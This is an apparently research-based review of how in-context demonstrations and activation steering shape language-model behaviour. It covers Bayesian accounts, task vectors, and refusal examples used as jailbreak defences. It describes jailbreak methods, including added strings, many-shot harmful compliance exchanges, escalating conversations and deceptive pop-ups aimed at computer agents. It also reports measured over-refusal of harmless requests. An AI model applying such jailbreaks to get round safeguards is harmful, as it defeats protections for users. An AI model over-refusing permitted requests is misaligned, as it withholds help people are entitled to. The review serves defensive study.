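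The formula also worked in several other tests. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the held-out correlation was again 0.98, although this model began to match a persona after only a few demonstrations. The correlation was 0.96 on a task with three possible answers, where the demonstrations swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. The model needed many more demonstrations for this task. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science. For these traits, the probability sometimes rose more sharply or levelled off earlier.

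### Limits of the tests

The formula predicts the effect of steering only within a limited range of strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the expected curve held for strengths up to 3 in either direction for the first three personas and up to 1.5 for the other two. Much stronger steering pushed the answers towards an even split between yes and no, even with many demonstrations in the prompt. In phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues could not tell whether that model represents the personas differently or whether their steering vectors failed to capture them, and they tried only one steering method, CAA.

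The formula describes averages over many prompts, so it does not predict the effect of a particular set of demonstrations. It also allows only two outcomes. Even in the three-label task, the experimenters tracked only the probability of the swapped label. Real replies often fit neither outcome, as with partial refusals.

The main tests did not cover refusal or factual sycophancy either. Bigelow and colleagues present their results as relevant to prompts that overcome refusals with many demonstrations, but agreeing in one word with a statement about oneself is a different task from refusing a request. They also did not vary the mix of demonstrations in the persona tests, so the fitted curves do not cover prompts that combine, for example, harmless and harmful requests.

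### Whether models follow Bayes' rule

A formula based on Bayes' rule can fit a model's behaviour well even if the model does nothing Bayesian. Coin tosses allow a stricter test because the right answer is known. After k heads in n tosses, an observer who began with no view about the coin should predict heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models often start with poor expectations but update them roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw 100 tosses one at a time. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones frequently became overconfident.

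Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models for a kind of consistency that Bayesian reasoning requires. Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a medical trial and has to predict another patient's result. It could predict directly, or first make up results for some of the missing patients. Its average prediction over many made-up sets should match its direct prediction, because invented data add no information. Models including Llama 2 and GPT-4 passed when they made up short sequences, but in some settings their predictions drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Those models are now old, but Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context.

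The size of the violation can depend on how the prompt presents the evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models either a list of 64 coin tosses or a sentence stating the number of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and calculated how many of them the original evidence counted for. For an ideal observer, both forms would count as 64 tosses, but for the models the list counted as 20 to 53 and the sentence as 9 to 151. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the counts, and both forms then counted as 58 to 67.

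Li and colleagues propose that the models re-read the text each time they answer rather than keeping a running tally. The results partly agree with the slowing growth in the formula. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next toss, a list of 64 tosses had only the effect of 17, and tosses after the first 32 added little. But the layout of the text also mattered. The same model used sixteen new tosses when they were on a separate line but ignored them when they continued the original list. If demonstrations work similarly, γ depends on how a prompt sets them out as well as on the behaviour they show, and estimates from separate chat messages may not hold for examples packed into one message.

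The same experiments also limit how far the formula applies to steering. In Bigelow and colleagues' tests, the steering vector stayed in place while the model read the prompt. Li and colleagues also tested adding a vector only once, at the end of the original tosses. Sixteen new tosses then removed most of its effect in two models with 8 billion weights, leaving at most 12% in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, whereas genuine earlier tosses kept over 40% of their influence. A neutral passage of the same length left the steering effect intact, so the new evidence removed it. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different design, the effect lasted about as well as that of real tosses.

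### What demonstrations change inside a model

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for the effect of demonstrations in the model's activations. They used simple tasks with one-token answers. For example, one prompt pairs "Apple" with "Red" and "Lime" with "Green", then gives "Corn". They showed the model demonstrations with an unrelated word as the question, recorded the activations just before it answered, and inserted them into a prompt with a new question and no demonstrations. This single "task vector" preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy achieved with demonstrations. Without either the vector or demonstrations, accuracy was only 10–20%. The vector could also override demonstrations. When the prompt demonstrated giving the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised correctly 77%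 of the time.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the task information to a small set of attention heads. They scrambled the answers in the demonstrations, restored the normal output of one head at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then summed the outputs of the most important heads into a "function vector" and inserted it into the model's activations on prompts without demonstrations. On six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. They counted only questions that the model could answer with ten demonstrations, so these figures measure how much of that ability the vector reproduced.

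Both results suggest that a model condenses demonstrations into a representation of the task, and that adding this representation can partly replace the demonstrations. This would help explain why steering might add to the effect of demonstrations. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures more specifically that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations.

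A prompt also seems to do more than shift activations in one direction. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, compared a model's activations for the same texts or images under two different instructions. A constant shift, with rotation and uniform scaling, explained much of the difference, but they needed a more flexible transformation that mixes the dimensions of the activations to come close to the arrangement that the second instruction produced. They did not test demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained demonstrations and were surprised to find that these worked less well than vectors from single questions when all the vectors had the same length.

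A simpler explanation of in-context learning is copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes "induction heads", attention heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and make that token more likely to come next. If "A B" appeared earlier, a new "A" makes "B" more likely. The paper presents evidence that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally.

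Later work suggests that this kind of copying contributes little to few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled attention heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. Disabling the heads that carry function vectors reduced accuracy substantially. In models with over a billion weights, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the leading function-vector heads stayed intact. Induction heads do affect the measure used in the earlier research, which was how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The two kinds of head are related, since some function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training.

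Copying seems to matter more when the demonstrations are wrong, as they are in a prompt where the assistant agrees with false claims. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 text-classification demonstrations with either correct labels or consistently swapped ones. They then decoded an answer from each layer's activations, as if the model stopped there. Accuracy was similar for both kinds of demonstration in the early layers, then diverged at a "critical layer". In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the divergence came between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets.

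With swapped labels, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 37.4% over 14 datasets. It rose to 47.7% when the experimenters switched off everything after layer 16, and to 47.6% when they switched off only the attention heads in those layers. Removing five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new one closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels on average. Accuracy with correct labels fell only slightly, and removing five random heads barely helped with swapped ones. The late layers therefore copy false labels from examples with a similar meaning, not just from repeated words. Most of the gap remained without the five heads, so they are only part of the mechanism.

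### Inference or copying

Either mechanism could produce the curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted. If copying heads push the model towards the demonstrated answer each time they find a similar example, the log-odds rise with the number of demonstrations. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so each new demonstration draws attention away from the others, which could slow the rise. The answers in the persona tests were split evenly between yes and no, which rules out copying the most common answer, but not copying the answers to similar statements.

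Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model random walks through networks of words, one arranged as a grid and the other as a ring, and asked it to name a possible next word. When a prompt mixed both walks over the same 16 words, the model's activations represented the grid and the ring separately. If the model were simply copying the steps it had observed, the activations should have blended the two.

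Their other main result is less decisive. When they moved activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, the model became more likely to choose grid steps that the ring prompt had never shown. But the grid prompt may have contained those steps, so the activations could have carried copied information. Adding a single grid-minus-ring vector recovered about 45% of the difference between the two prompts, but it was much less effective for steps the prompt had not shown. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model uses both inference and copying.

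That is also the best reading of the wider evidence. Task vectors are hard to explain as literal copying, while the heads that reproduce false labels show that inference doesn't explain everything. The strict tests of Bayes' rule are evidence against treating the formula as a description of the model's computation, though it can still summarise average behaviour well. The formula may also need adjusting for ordinary prose. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that a model's beliefs follow smooth paths as it reads free text, but that the amount of evidence varies enormously between texts. Two refusals worded differently may therefore provide different amounts of evidence, whereas the formula gives every demonstration at the same position the same weight.

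Either copying or Bayesian inference could lead a model to over-refuse after a run of refusals, so over-refusal would not show which mechanism was at work. If every demonstration refuses a harmful request, "refuse everything" explains the prompt as well as "refuse harmful requests" does, so even a perfect Bayesian reasoner could start to refuse harmless requests.

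## Examples that show the model refusing

A developer can try to make a model decline harmful requests more reliably by adding a few examples of polite refusals to the prompt. Each example pairs a harmful request with a short reply that declines it, often with a reason. For example, a user asks how to get into someone else's email account, and the assistant replies that it can't help because this would violate the person's privacy. The developer writes the pairs once, and the software inserts them between the system prompt and each user's first message. The model processes them as earlier turns of the same chat, although the user never sees them.

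### What refusals should change

Most chat models already decline plainly worded harmful requests, so example refusals in the prompt can add little there. They can help more against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Experiments usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the jailbreak gets a harmful answer.

The evidence account predicts that demonstrated refusals both help and harm. Suppose that, after a jailbreak prompt, three rules could describe the assistant: it refuses only harmful requests, it refuses all requests, or it answers everything. The starting probabilities below are invented. Each demonstrated refusal of a harmful request has a probability of 0.95 under either of the first two rules and 0.1 under the third. A normal answer to a harmless request has a probability of 0.05 if the assistant refuses everything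 and 0.95 otherwise.

| Rule | At the start | After three refusals | After three refusals and one harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only harmful requests | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Refuse everything | 5% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Answer everything | 45% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Three refusals almost rule out an assistant that answers everything. "Refuse only harmful requests" stays ten times as likely as "refuse everything", because both rules predict the refusals equally well. The probability of "refuse everything" therefore nearly doubles. Adding one harmless request with a normal answer raises the ratio from 10 to 190. If models work this way, a developer should include some ordinary exchanges with the refusals.

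### In-context defence

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced this use of refusals as "in-context defence" in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of about 500, and gave some of them to the chat model Vicuna without a jailbreak to collect refusals. They then put one or two of these pairs of request and refusal before each test request. The table shows the success rates of two attacks with no refusals, one refusal and two. One attack adds a meaningless string of text after the request, and the other uses a second model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

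| Model | Added string | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60% → 12% → 4% | 59% → 51% → 48% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% → 0% → 0% | 26% → 16% → 2% |
| Qwen-7B | 35% → 22% → 21% | 43% → 14% → 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% → 0% → 0% | 20% → 8% → 2% |

A single example of a refusal often protected the model more than a written safety instruction, which lowered the added string's success rate against Vicuna only from 60% to 39%. The refusals gave weaker protection when the attacker could tailor the string to a prompt that already contained them. In that test, two refusals lowered the average success rate across the three open models from 65% to 40%.

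Wei, Wang and colleagues also derived a number of refusals that should be enough. They treat a model's replies as a mixture of a harmful distribution, with weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. Each refusal favours the safe distribution by at least Δ, measured as a log-ratio of probabilities. To bring the expected harmfulness of a reply, on a scale from 0 to 1, within ε of the safe distribution's, it is enough to use k refusals, where

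k ≥ (1/Δ) × [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)]

With Δ = 1, ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, four refusals are enough. If a jailbreak raises λ to 0.6, the number rises only to five. The derivation assumes that each refusal adds at least a fixed amount of evidence, but real demonstrations have diminishing returns. It also covers only harmful requests, so it gives no limit on over-refusal.

Ordinary helpfulness barely changed. With two example refusals in the prompt, GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a test of general assistance, went from 8.89 to 9.24, and Vicuna's from 6.68 to 6.59. On the language tasks of GLUE, GPT-4 rose from 88.1 to 89.4 and Vicuna fell from 70.3 to 69.8. Wei, Wang and colleagues concluded that their method, unlike filters that block suspicious prompts, does not reject harmless requests. MT-Bench and GLUE could not establish this, because neither focuses on harmless requests that look harmful.

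### The cost in harmless requests

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured that drawback on XSTest in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, which compares 11 defences on six open models. The table shows results for five of the models without and with in-context defence. The harmful requests used no jailbreak. The last column gives d′, a measure of how well a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, calculated from the other two columns.

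| Model | Harmful requests accepted | Harmless requests fully refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% → 13.0% | 6.8% → 11.7% | 2.4 → 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1% → 12.5% | 6.4% → 7.2% | 2.7 → 2.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% → 35.0% | 0.4% → 2.4% | 3.2 → 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 31.5% → 26.0% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0% → 15.6% | 8.0% → 6.4% | 2.4 → 2.5 |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite behaved as the evidence account predicts for refusals alone, refusing more requests of both kinds and distinguishing them about as well as before. Mistral got worse on both counts, which the account does not predict. The d′ values for Mistral and Phi are rough, since a refusal rate below 1% means the model refused only one or two of XSTest's harmless requests. Still, none of the five models clearly got better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

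The refusal examples also made models refuse more requests that do not sound harmful. On a set of 1,000 safe questions from real users, Llama-3.1-8B's full refusals rose from 1.6% to 4.3%, while the rates for Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen rose by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Llama's accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 36%, although its score on GSM8K stayed at 81%. Some other defences caused far more refusals of harmless requests. One that has the model examine the request before answering made Mistral fully refuse 80.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

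A model's own refusal earlier in a conversation may act like a demonstration. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a small request on its own with the same request after a larger one. On requests from public test sets that the models tended to refuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 16 points less often after it had refused the larger request, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 28 points less often. These comparisons include only conversations in which the model refused the larger request, so the refusal may not be the whole cause. The effect also depends on the kind of request. When the small request was only for a verdict on a question, Claude Opus 5 answered 36.5 points more often after the larger one.

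### Role prompts and task prompts

Developers usually combine demonstrations with a system prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested whether the effect of the demonstrations depends on how that prompt is worded. Their role prompt begins "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant", and their task prompt begins "Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses". They combined each prompt with either three refusals or three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France.

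They put each of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests into six jailbreak templates, making 3,120 test prompts, and used a classifier to judge whether each reply was safe. The table shows the percentage of safe replies with no defence and with each system prompt alone. The other columns show the change in percentage points when demonstrations were used with the system prompt.

| Model | No defence | Role prompt | + harmless | + refusals | Task prompt | + harmless | + refusals |
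|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | +4.3 | +3.9 | 96.0 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | +1.0 | −1.9 | 93.1 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.5 | 95.5 | −0.4 | +2.2 | 92.7 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 79.0 | 94.6 | +0.6 | +4.5 | 96.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 52.0 | 90.8 | −5.0 | −13.2 | 77.4 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
| Average of all five | 75.5 | 94.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 91.1 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
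| Average without reasoning | 81.4 | 96.0 | +1.4 | +2.2 | 94.6 | −7.0 | −6.9 |

Wang, Yang and colleagues summarise the average effect of harmless examples as +2.0 points with the role prompt and −6.6 with the task prompt. These averages cover different models. The −6.6 includes the reasoning mode, but the role prompt's average is only +0.1 with that mode and +1.4 without it. The published +2.0 matches the average of only the three models that improved.

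The prompts still differ after this correction, but mostly because of losses with the task prompt rather than gains with the role prompt. The largest loss was 21.2 points, for Qwen-7B, which left it at 75.3%, below its 79.0% with no defence. Llama-2 also ended up below its undefended rate when harmless examples were added to the task prompt.

The pattern has exceptions and gets weaker on other tests. Harmless examples helped Qwen3-8B with the task prompt, and on HarmBench, demonstrations raised its safe rate with that prompt from 84.8% to 93.2%. With the role prompt, the average change over all four test sets was −0.6 points for harmless examples and −0.9 for refusals. With the task prompt, the averages were −3.0 and −4.0. The results varied by more than these averages, with standard deviations of 3 to 8 points. The experimenters always used three examples, so they did not measure whether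 more would widen the gap.

### Reasoning modes

Reasoning made the models less safe even without demonstrations. On direct harmful requests, Pangu's safe rate was 99.8% with reasoning off and 75.0% with it on. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 99.0% and 97.3%. Jailbreaks lowered Qwen3-8B's rates to 75.6% with reasoning off and 52.0% with it on, which widened the gap.

The demonstration experiment tested only one model in reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B, and adding examples made it less safe in all four combinations of prompt and example type. Examples of refusals lowered its safe rate the most, from 90.8% to 77.6% with the role prompt and from 77.4% to 61.5% with the task prompt. Both rates were still above the 52.0% with no defence, so the system prompts helped overall.

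Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that each reasoning step gives a jailbreak another chance to draw the model towards compliance, but they did not examine the reasoning to check this. The greater distance between the refusals and the answer could explain why the refusals helped less, but not why adding them made the model less safe than it was with the system prompt alone.

### Does attention explain the contrast?

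Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the losses with the task prompt to diluted attention, since any added text leaves less attention for the instruction. In their formula, the instruction's share is roughly proportional to L₀/(L₀ + L_F), where L₀ is the length of the instruction and L_F the length of the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are three times as long as the instruction, this ratio falls from 1 to a quarter.

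The formula is the same whether the instruction describes a role or a task. The two prompts are also similar in length, at 22 and 26 words, and both come at the start, so dilution should weaken them about equally. Wang, Yang and colleagues reply that a model attends more to the first tokens of a prompt, but that would protect the task prompt as well.

The contrast therefore depends on their other claim, that demonstrations reinforce a role. They reason that a role prompt makes the model expect a safe assistant, and that examples of safe behaviour are then evidence for that assistant. But three refusals should also be evidence that the task is to respond safely. It's even less clear why a question about the capital of France should support a safe role but undermine a safe task. The prompts also don't contrast cleanly, because the second sentence of each directly tells the model to refuse harmful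 requests.

Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the larger average loss from refusal examples to their greater length, but the results do not fit this explanation well. The one refusal they print has 22 words, including the question, while the one harmless exchange has 25. Without the reasoning mode, both kinds of example caused almost the same loss with the task prompt, and the harmless ones caused a larger loss for Llama-2 and Qwen-7B.

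They did not measure attention. A better test would add unrelated text of the same length to both prompts and vary only whether the opening sentence gives a role or a task. The results so far show that demonstrations can weaken a safety instruction, but not that role prompts are immune.

The safe rates also don't account for over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a classifier for harmful content would label a needless refusal "safe". A model can therefore raise its safe rate by refusing more. Wang, Yang and colleagues did use XSTest, but they put both its harmful and harmless requests into jailbreak templates. Llama-2 refused 83.4% of the resulting prompts. Even if it refused all the harmful ones, it must also have refused about 70% of the harmless ones. The templates may have caused some of those refusals, and there is no comparison of over-refusal with and without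 demonstrations.

### The position of a safety example

The example refusals discussed so far all came before the user's request. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, put one after it. Their method, SafeEnd, adds the same short exchange to every prompt, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. This allows a direct test of whether the refusal's position matters, though the exchange is not a demonstration in the usual sense.

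They tested it against long prompts, in which an attacker tries to erode the model's refusals with 32 harmful exchanges that show compliance, and against conversations that gradually become more harmful. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attack and test set | No safety example | At the beginning | In the middle | At the end, after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt, HarmBench | 63.5% | 58.0% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
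| Long prompt, AdvBench | 74.8% | 69.0% | 51.2% | 4.5% |
| Gradual conversation, HarmBench | 77.0% | 71.5% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| Gradual conversation, AdvBench | 86.2% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

The same example had about ten times as much effect at the end of the long prompts as at the beginning. The position of examples seems to matter more than how many there are. In the same study, in-context defence with ten refusals lowered the attack success rate for long prompts on HarmBench only from 63.5% to 55.0%. Wei, Wang and colleagues had found a similar weakness when refusals came first. Two refusals followed by ten harmful exchanges lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna from 87% to 56%.

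SafeEnd also kept the rate below 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.5% for DeepSeek-V3 as the context grew from 32 harmful exchanges to 256. Without it, Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, and DeepSeek's reached 12.1%. The size of Qwen's improvement is uncertain because the study's main results give its undefended rate at 32 exchanges as 39.5%, not 22.0%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues interpret each example as a small, temporary training step. In this interpretation, harmful exchanges push the model's activations at the request away from refusal, and the safety example pushes them back. These pushes would add up to the same total in any order, so this simple form of the theory does not explain why position matters so much. Text after a request also cannot change the activations at the request, because these models process each token using only the tokens before it. The safety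 example must therefore act on later tokens, including the reply. A simpler explanation is that text immediately before the reply has a stronger influence. The formula for demonstrations and steering also leaves out order, so it would not predict this effect.

The measured increase in over-refusal was small. The table compares the undefended models with SafeEnd and with MUSE, a defence that retrains the model. OKTest, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse.

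| Over-refusal rate | No defence | SafeEnd | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 9.0% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest | 8.0% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 19.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OKTest | 1.6% | 3.2% | 11.6% |

The largest increase was on OKTest for Qwen2.5-7B, where a low rate doubled. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by at most 0.3 points in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

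All four models had attack success rates of exactly 0.0% on every test with multi-turn attacks, including one where GPT-4o's rate had been 100%. These rates may not mean that the models refused the harmful requests. When a refused question follows the user's request, a model might respond to that question and never return to the request, and the classifier would count the reply as safe. The good scores on GSM8K and the over-refusal tests suggest that models do return to harmless requests, but reading the replies to harmful requests would show whether they return to those too.

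### Examples that reduce over-refusal

The wording of a refusal can change its side effects. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the stock sentence that declines a request from the reason that follows it. A reply with only the reason might explain that an act is illegal and dangerous but leave out "I can't help". They tested base models, which have no assistant training, using a prompt with three ordinary exchanges and two safety examples. They varied only the wording of the replies in the safety examples.

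| Model and reply in the safety examples | Harmless requests refused (XSTest / OKTest) | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, stock sentence | 42% / 35% | 6% / 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stock sentence and reason | 48% / 35% | 4% / 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reason only | 19% / 16% | 6% / 6% |
| Mistral-7B, stock sentence | 48% / 47% | 0% / 1% |
| Mistral-7B, stock sentence and reason | 51% / 52% | 0% / 4% |
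| Mistral-7B, reason only | 28% / 32% | 0% / 4% |

Removing the stock sentence from the fuller reply cut Llama's refusals on XSTest from 48% to 19%. Llama also answered slightly more harmful requests, while Mistral's rate of answering them did not change. d′, calculated from the XSTest and MaliciousInstruct rates, rose from 1.9 to 2.4 for Llama and from 1.7 to 2.3 for Mistral, so both models became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more compliant.

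A model can copy a stock opening in reply to any request, whereas a reason has to fit the request. Kim and Kim trained Llama on such replies, and their results support this explanation. When every safety reply gave only a reason, the model answered 71% of XSTest's harmless requests. When the same replies all began with "Thank you for asking!", which is not a refusal, it answered 44%. With a stock refusal it answered 39%, so most of the drop came from having a fixed opening.

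The result may not apply to chat models, which have already learned to use stock refusals in training. All three versions of the prompt also contained ordinary exchanges, but over-refusal was still heavy when the safety examples included the stock sentence. Adding a few harmless answers therefore prevents over-refusal less reliably than the Bayesian calculation suggests.

Yang, Ci and Shou (2025), in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, included harmless examples to prevent false alarms. They studied agents that operate a computer from screenshots, where the threat is a deceptive pop-up window rather than a harmful user. Some examples showed the agent recognizing and ignoring a pop-up, and others showed it finding nothing unusual and continuing its task. With GPT-4o, the share of successful pop-up attacks fell from 58.3% to 5.1%. Success on tasks with no attack rose from 40.3% to 45.8%,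 but in a separate test on web pages it fell from 87.7% to 84.8%.

In further pop-up tests, which always included three harmless examples, one defensive example lowered attack success to 2.2% and three lowered it to 0.3%. When the three defensive examples showed a different style of window or trick from the real case, the rate was 6.4%, so resemblance matters somewhat. Yang and colleagues never removed the harmless examples, so they did not show that those examples kept false alarms down.

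The most direct approach would be to pair a harmful request that the assistant refuses with a similar harmless one that it answers. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains on such pairs. Both requests in a pair concern the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other for persuasion that the model should refuse to write. Adding the pairs to the training data sharply reduced over-refusal on new requests near this boundary, while the refusal rate on requests the model should decline stayed high. Training on many pairs is different from putting two or three in a prompt. An experiment could test the prompt version by comparing prompts that contain matched pairs with prompts that contain the same number of refusals alone, on both harmful and harmless requests.

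## Examples that show the model complying

A prompt that contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can make a model less likely to refuse. It is less clear what the model learns from these examples. They show an assistant doing what a user asked, but so do harmless examples, such as one where a user asks for a recipe and gets it. If models learn only a general habit of compliance, harmless examples should also weaken refusal, and adding them to a prompt is risky. If models respond to what the user asked for, harmless examples should have no effect on refusal or may even strengthen it.

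### Three hypotheses

Dai and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* by mixing two kinds of example. Harmful examples pair a harmful request with an answer that complies, and harmless examples pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer. They measured how often models complied with a new harmful request and compared three hypotheses.

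| Hypothesis | What compliance depends on | Same total, larger harmful share | Same harmful examples, more harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total count | The number of examples of either kind | No change | Same effect as adding harmful ones |
| Harmful count | The number of harmful examples | Compliance rises | No change |
| Joint count | Both numbers, with different weights | Compliance usually rises | Compliance rises or falls |

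The harmful-count hypothesis assumes that harmless examples give the model no new information, because it answers harmless requests anyway. Under the joint-count hypothesis, harmless examples can either raise compliance with harmful requests, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or lower it, which they call dilution.

At least in its simplest form, the evidence account supports the harmful-count hypothesis. An assistant that refuses only harmful requests and one that answers everything are equally likely to answer a harmless question, so a harmless example should not change their relative odds.

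Dai and Patel tested four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. The 1,404 test requests came from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the harmful part of WildGuard-test. In each condition, every request ran twice with different randomly drawn examples, which gave 2,808 replies. A classifier identified the refusals, and every other reply counted as compliance, even if it was garbled or useless. The compliance rates therefore do not measure how much harmful content the models produced.

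### Harmful and harmless examples have different effects

Dai and Patel tested the total-count hypothesis by fixing the total at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 examples and varying the harmful share from none to all in steps of a quarter. At every total, compliance by Llama, OLMo and Gemma differed between the five shares by more than chance would explain (chi-squared test), and it generally rose with the harmful share. The two kinds of example are therefore clearly not interchangeable for these three models.

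The result also held when the harmless examples came from OR-Bench, whose requests sound harmful but are not, and when they closely resembled the harmful examples in form. The one exception was OLMo with four OR-Bench examples, where the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Differences in topic or style therefore cannot explain the general result.

Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish between the two kinds of example, but the evidence for GPT-OSS is thin. Its compliance stayed low whatever the prompt contained, which made it hard to tell whether one kind affected it more than the other. When the harmless examples were ordinary conversations, the difference was significant at four of the six totals. It was significant at two when they came from OR-Bench and at none when they resembled the harmful examples.

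### What harmless examples add

The next test held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added different numbers of harmless ones. Dai and Patel fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the log-odds of an outcome:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b is the number of harmless ones. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined when a count is zero. The coefficient β₂ distinguishes between the remaining hypotheses. It should be zero if only harmful examples matter, positive if there is amplification, and negative if there is dilution.

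Suppose a prompt has 31 harmless examples and the logarithms are natural. Then log(N_b + 1) is log 32, or 3.47. For Llama, β₂ is −0.178, so the harmless examples change the log-odds of compliance by −0.178 × 3.47 = −0.62, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.62) = 0.54. The same calculation gives the other factors in the table.

| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Odds of compliance multiplied by, with 31 harmless examples |
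|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |

If harmful examples had brought Llama's compliance rate to 50%, adding 31 harmless ones would lower it to about 35%. The same addition would raise GPT-OSS's rate from 10% to only about 11%. Dai and Patel do not specify the base of the logarithm. With base 10, the factors would be closer to 1 (0.76 for Llama and 1.05 for GPT-OSS), but each effect would have the same direction.

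The logarithm also implies diminishing returns. The first harmless example produces a fifth of the total effect of 31 examples, as much as the last sixteen combined.

Each regression used about 42,000 replies, enough to detect very small effects. GPT-OSS's amplification is statistically significant (p = 0.011) but too small to matter much in practice. OLMo's result is not significant, but its p-value of 0.11 implies a 95% interval for β₂ of roughly −0.026 to +0.003, which excludes anything close to the dilution in Llama or Gemma. The harmful-count hypothesis therefore fits OLMo well, while the results for Llama and Gemma require the joint-count hypothesis.

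Mixing in enough harmless examples can more than cancel the effect of the harmful ones. When 16 of 64 examples were harmful and the rest harmless, Llama's compliance was 10.5 points lower than with no examples. It was 7.0 points higher than with no examples when 32 were harmful, and 17.0 points higher when 48 were.

### Possible causes of dilution

Dai and Patel suggest that Llama and Gemma infer a "helpful and harmless" persona from the ordinary exchanges, which makes them more likely to refuse. They base this on the models' replies and did not observe it inside the models. Their explanation also adds an assumption to the simple evidence account, that ordinary exchanges are more typical of a well-behaved assistant than of one that answers everything, perhaps because the two kinds of assistant appear in different kinds of training text.

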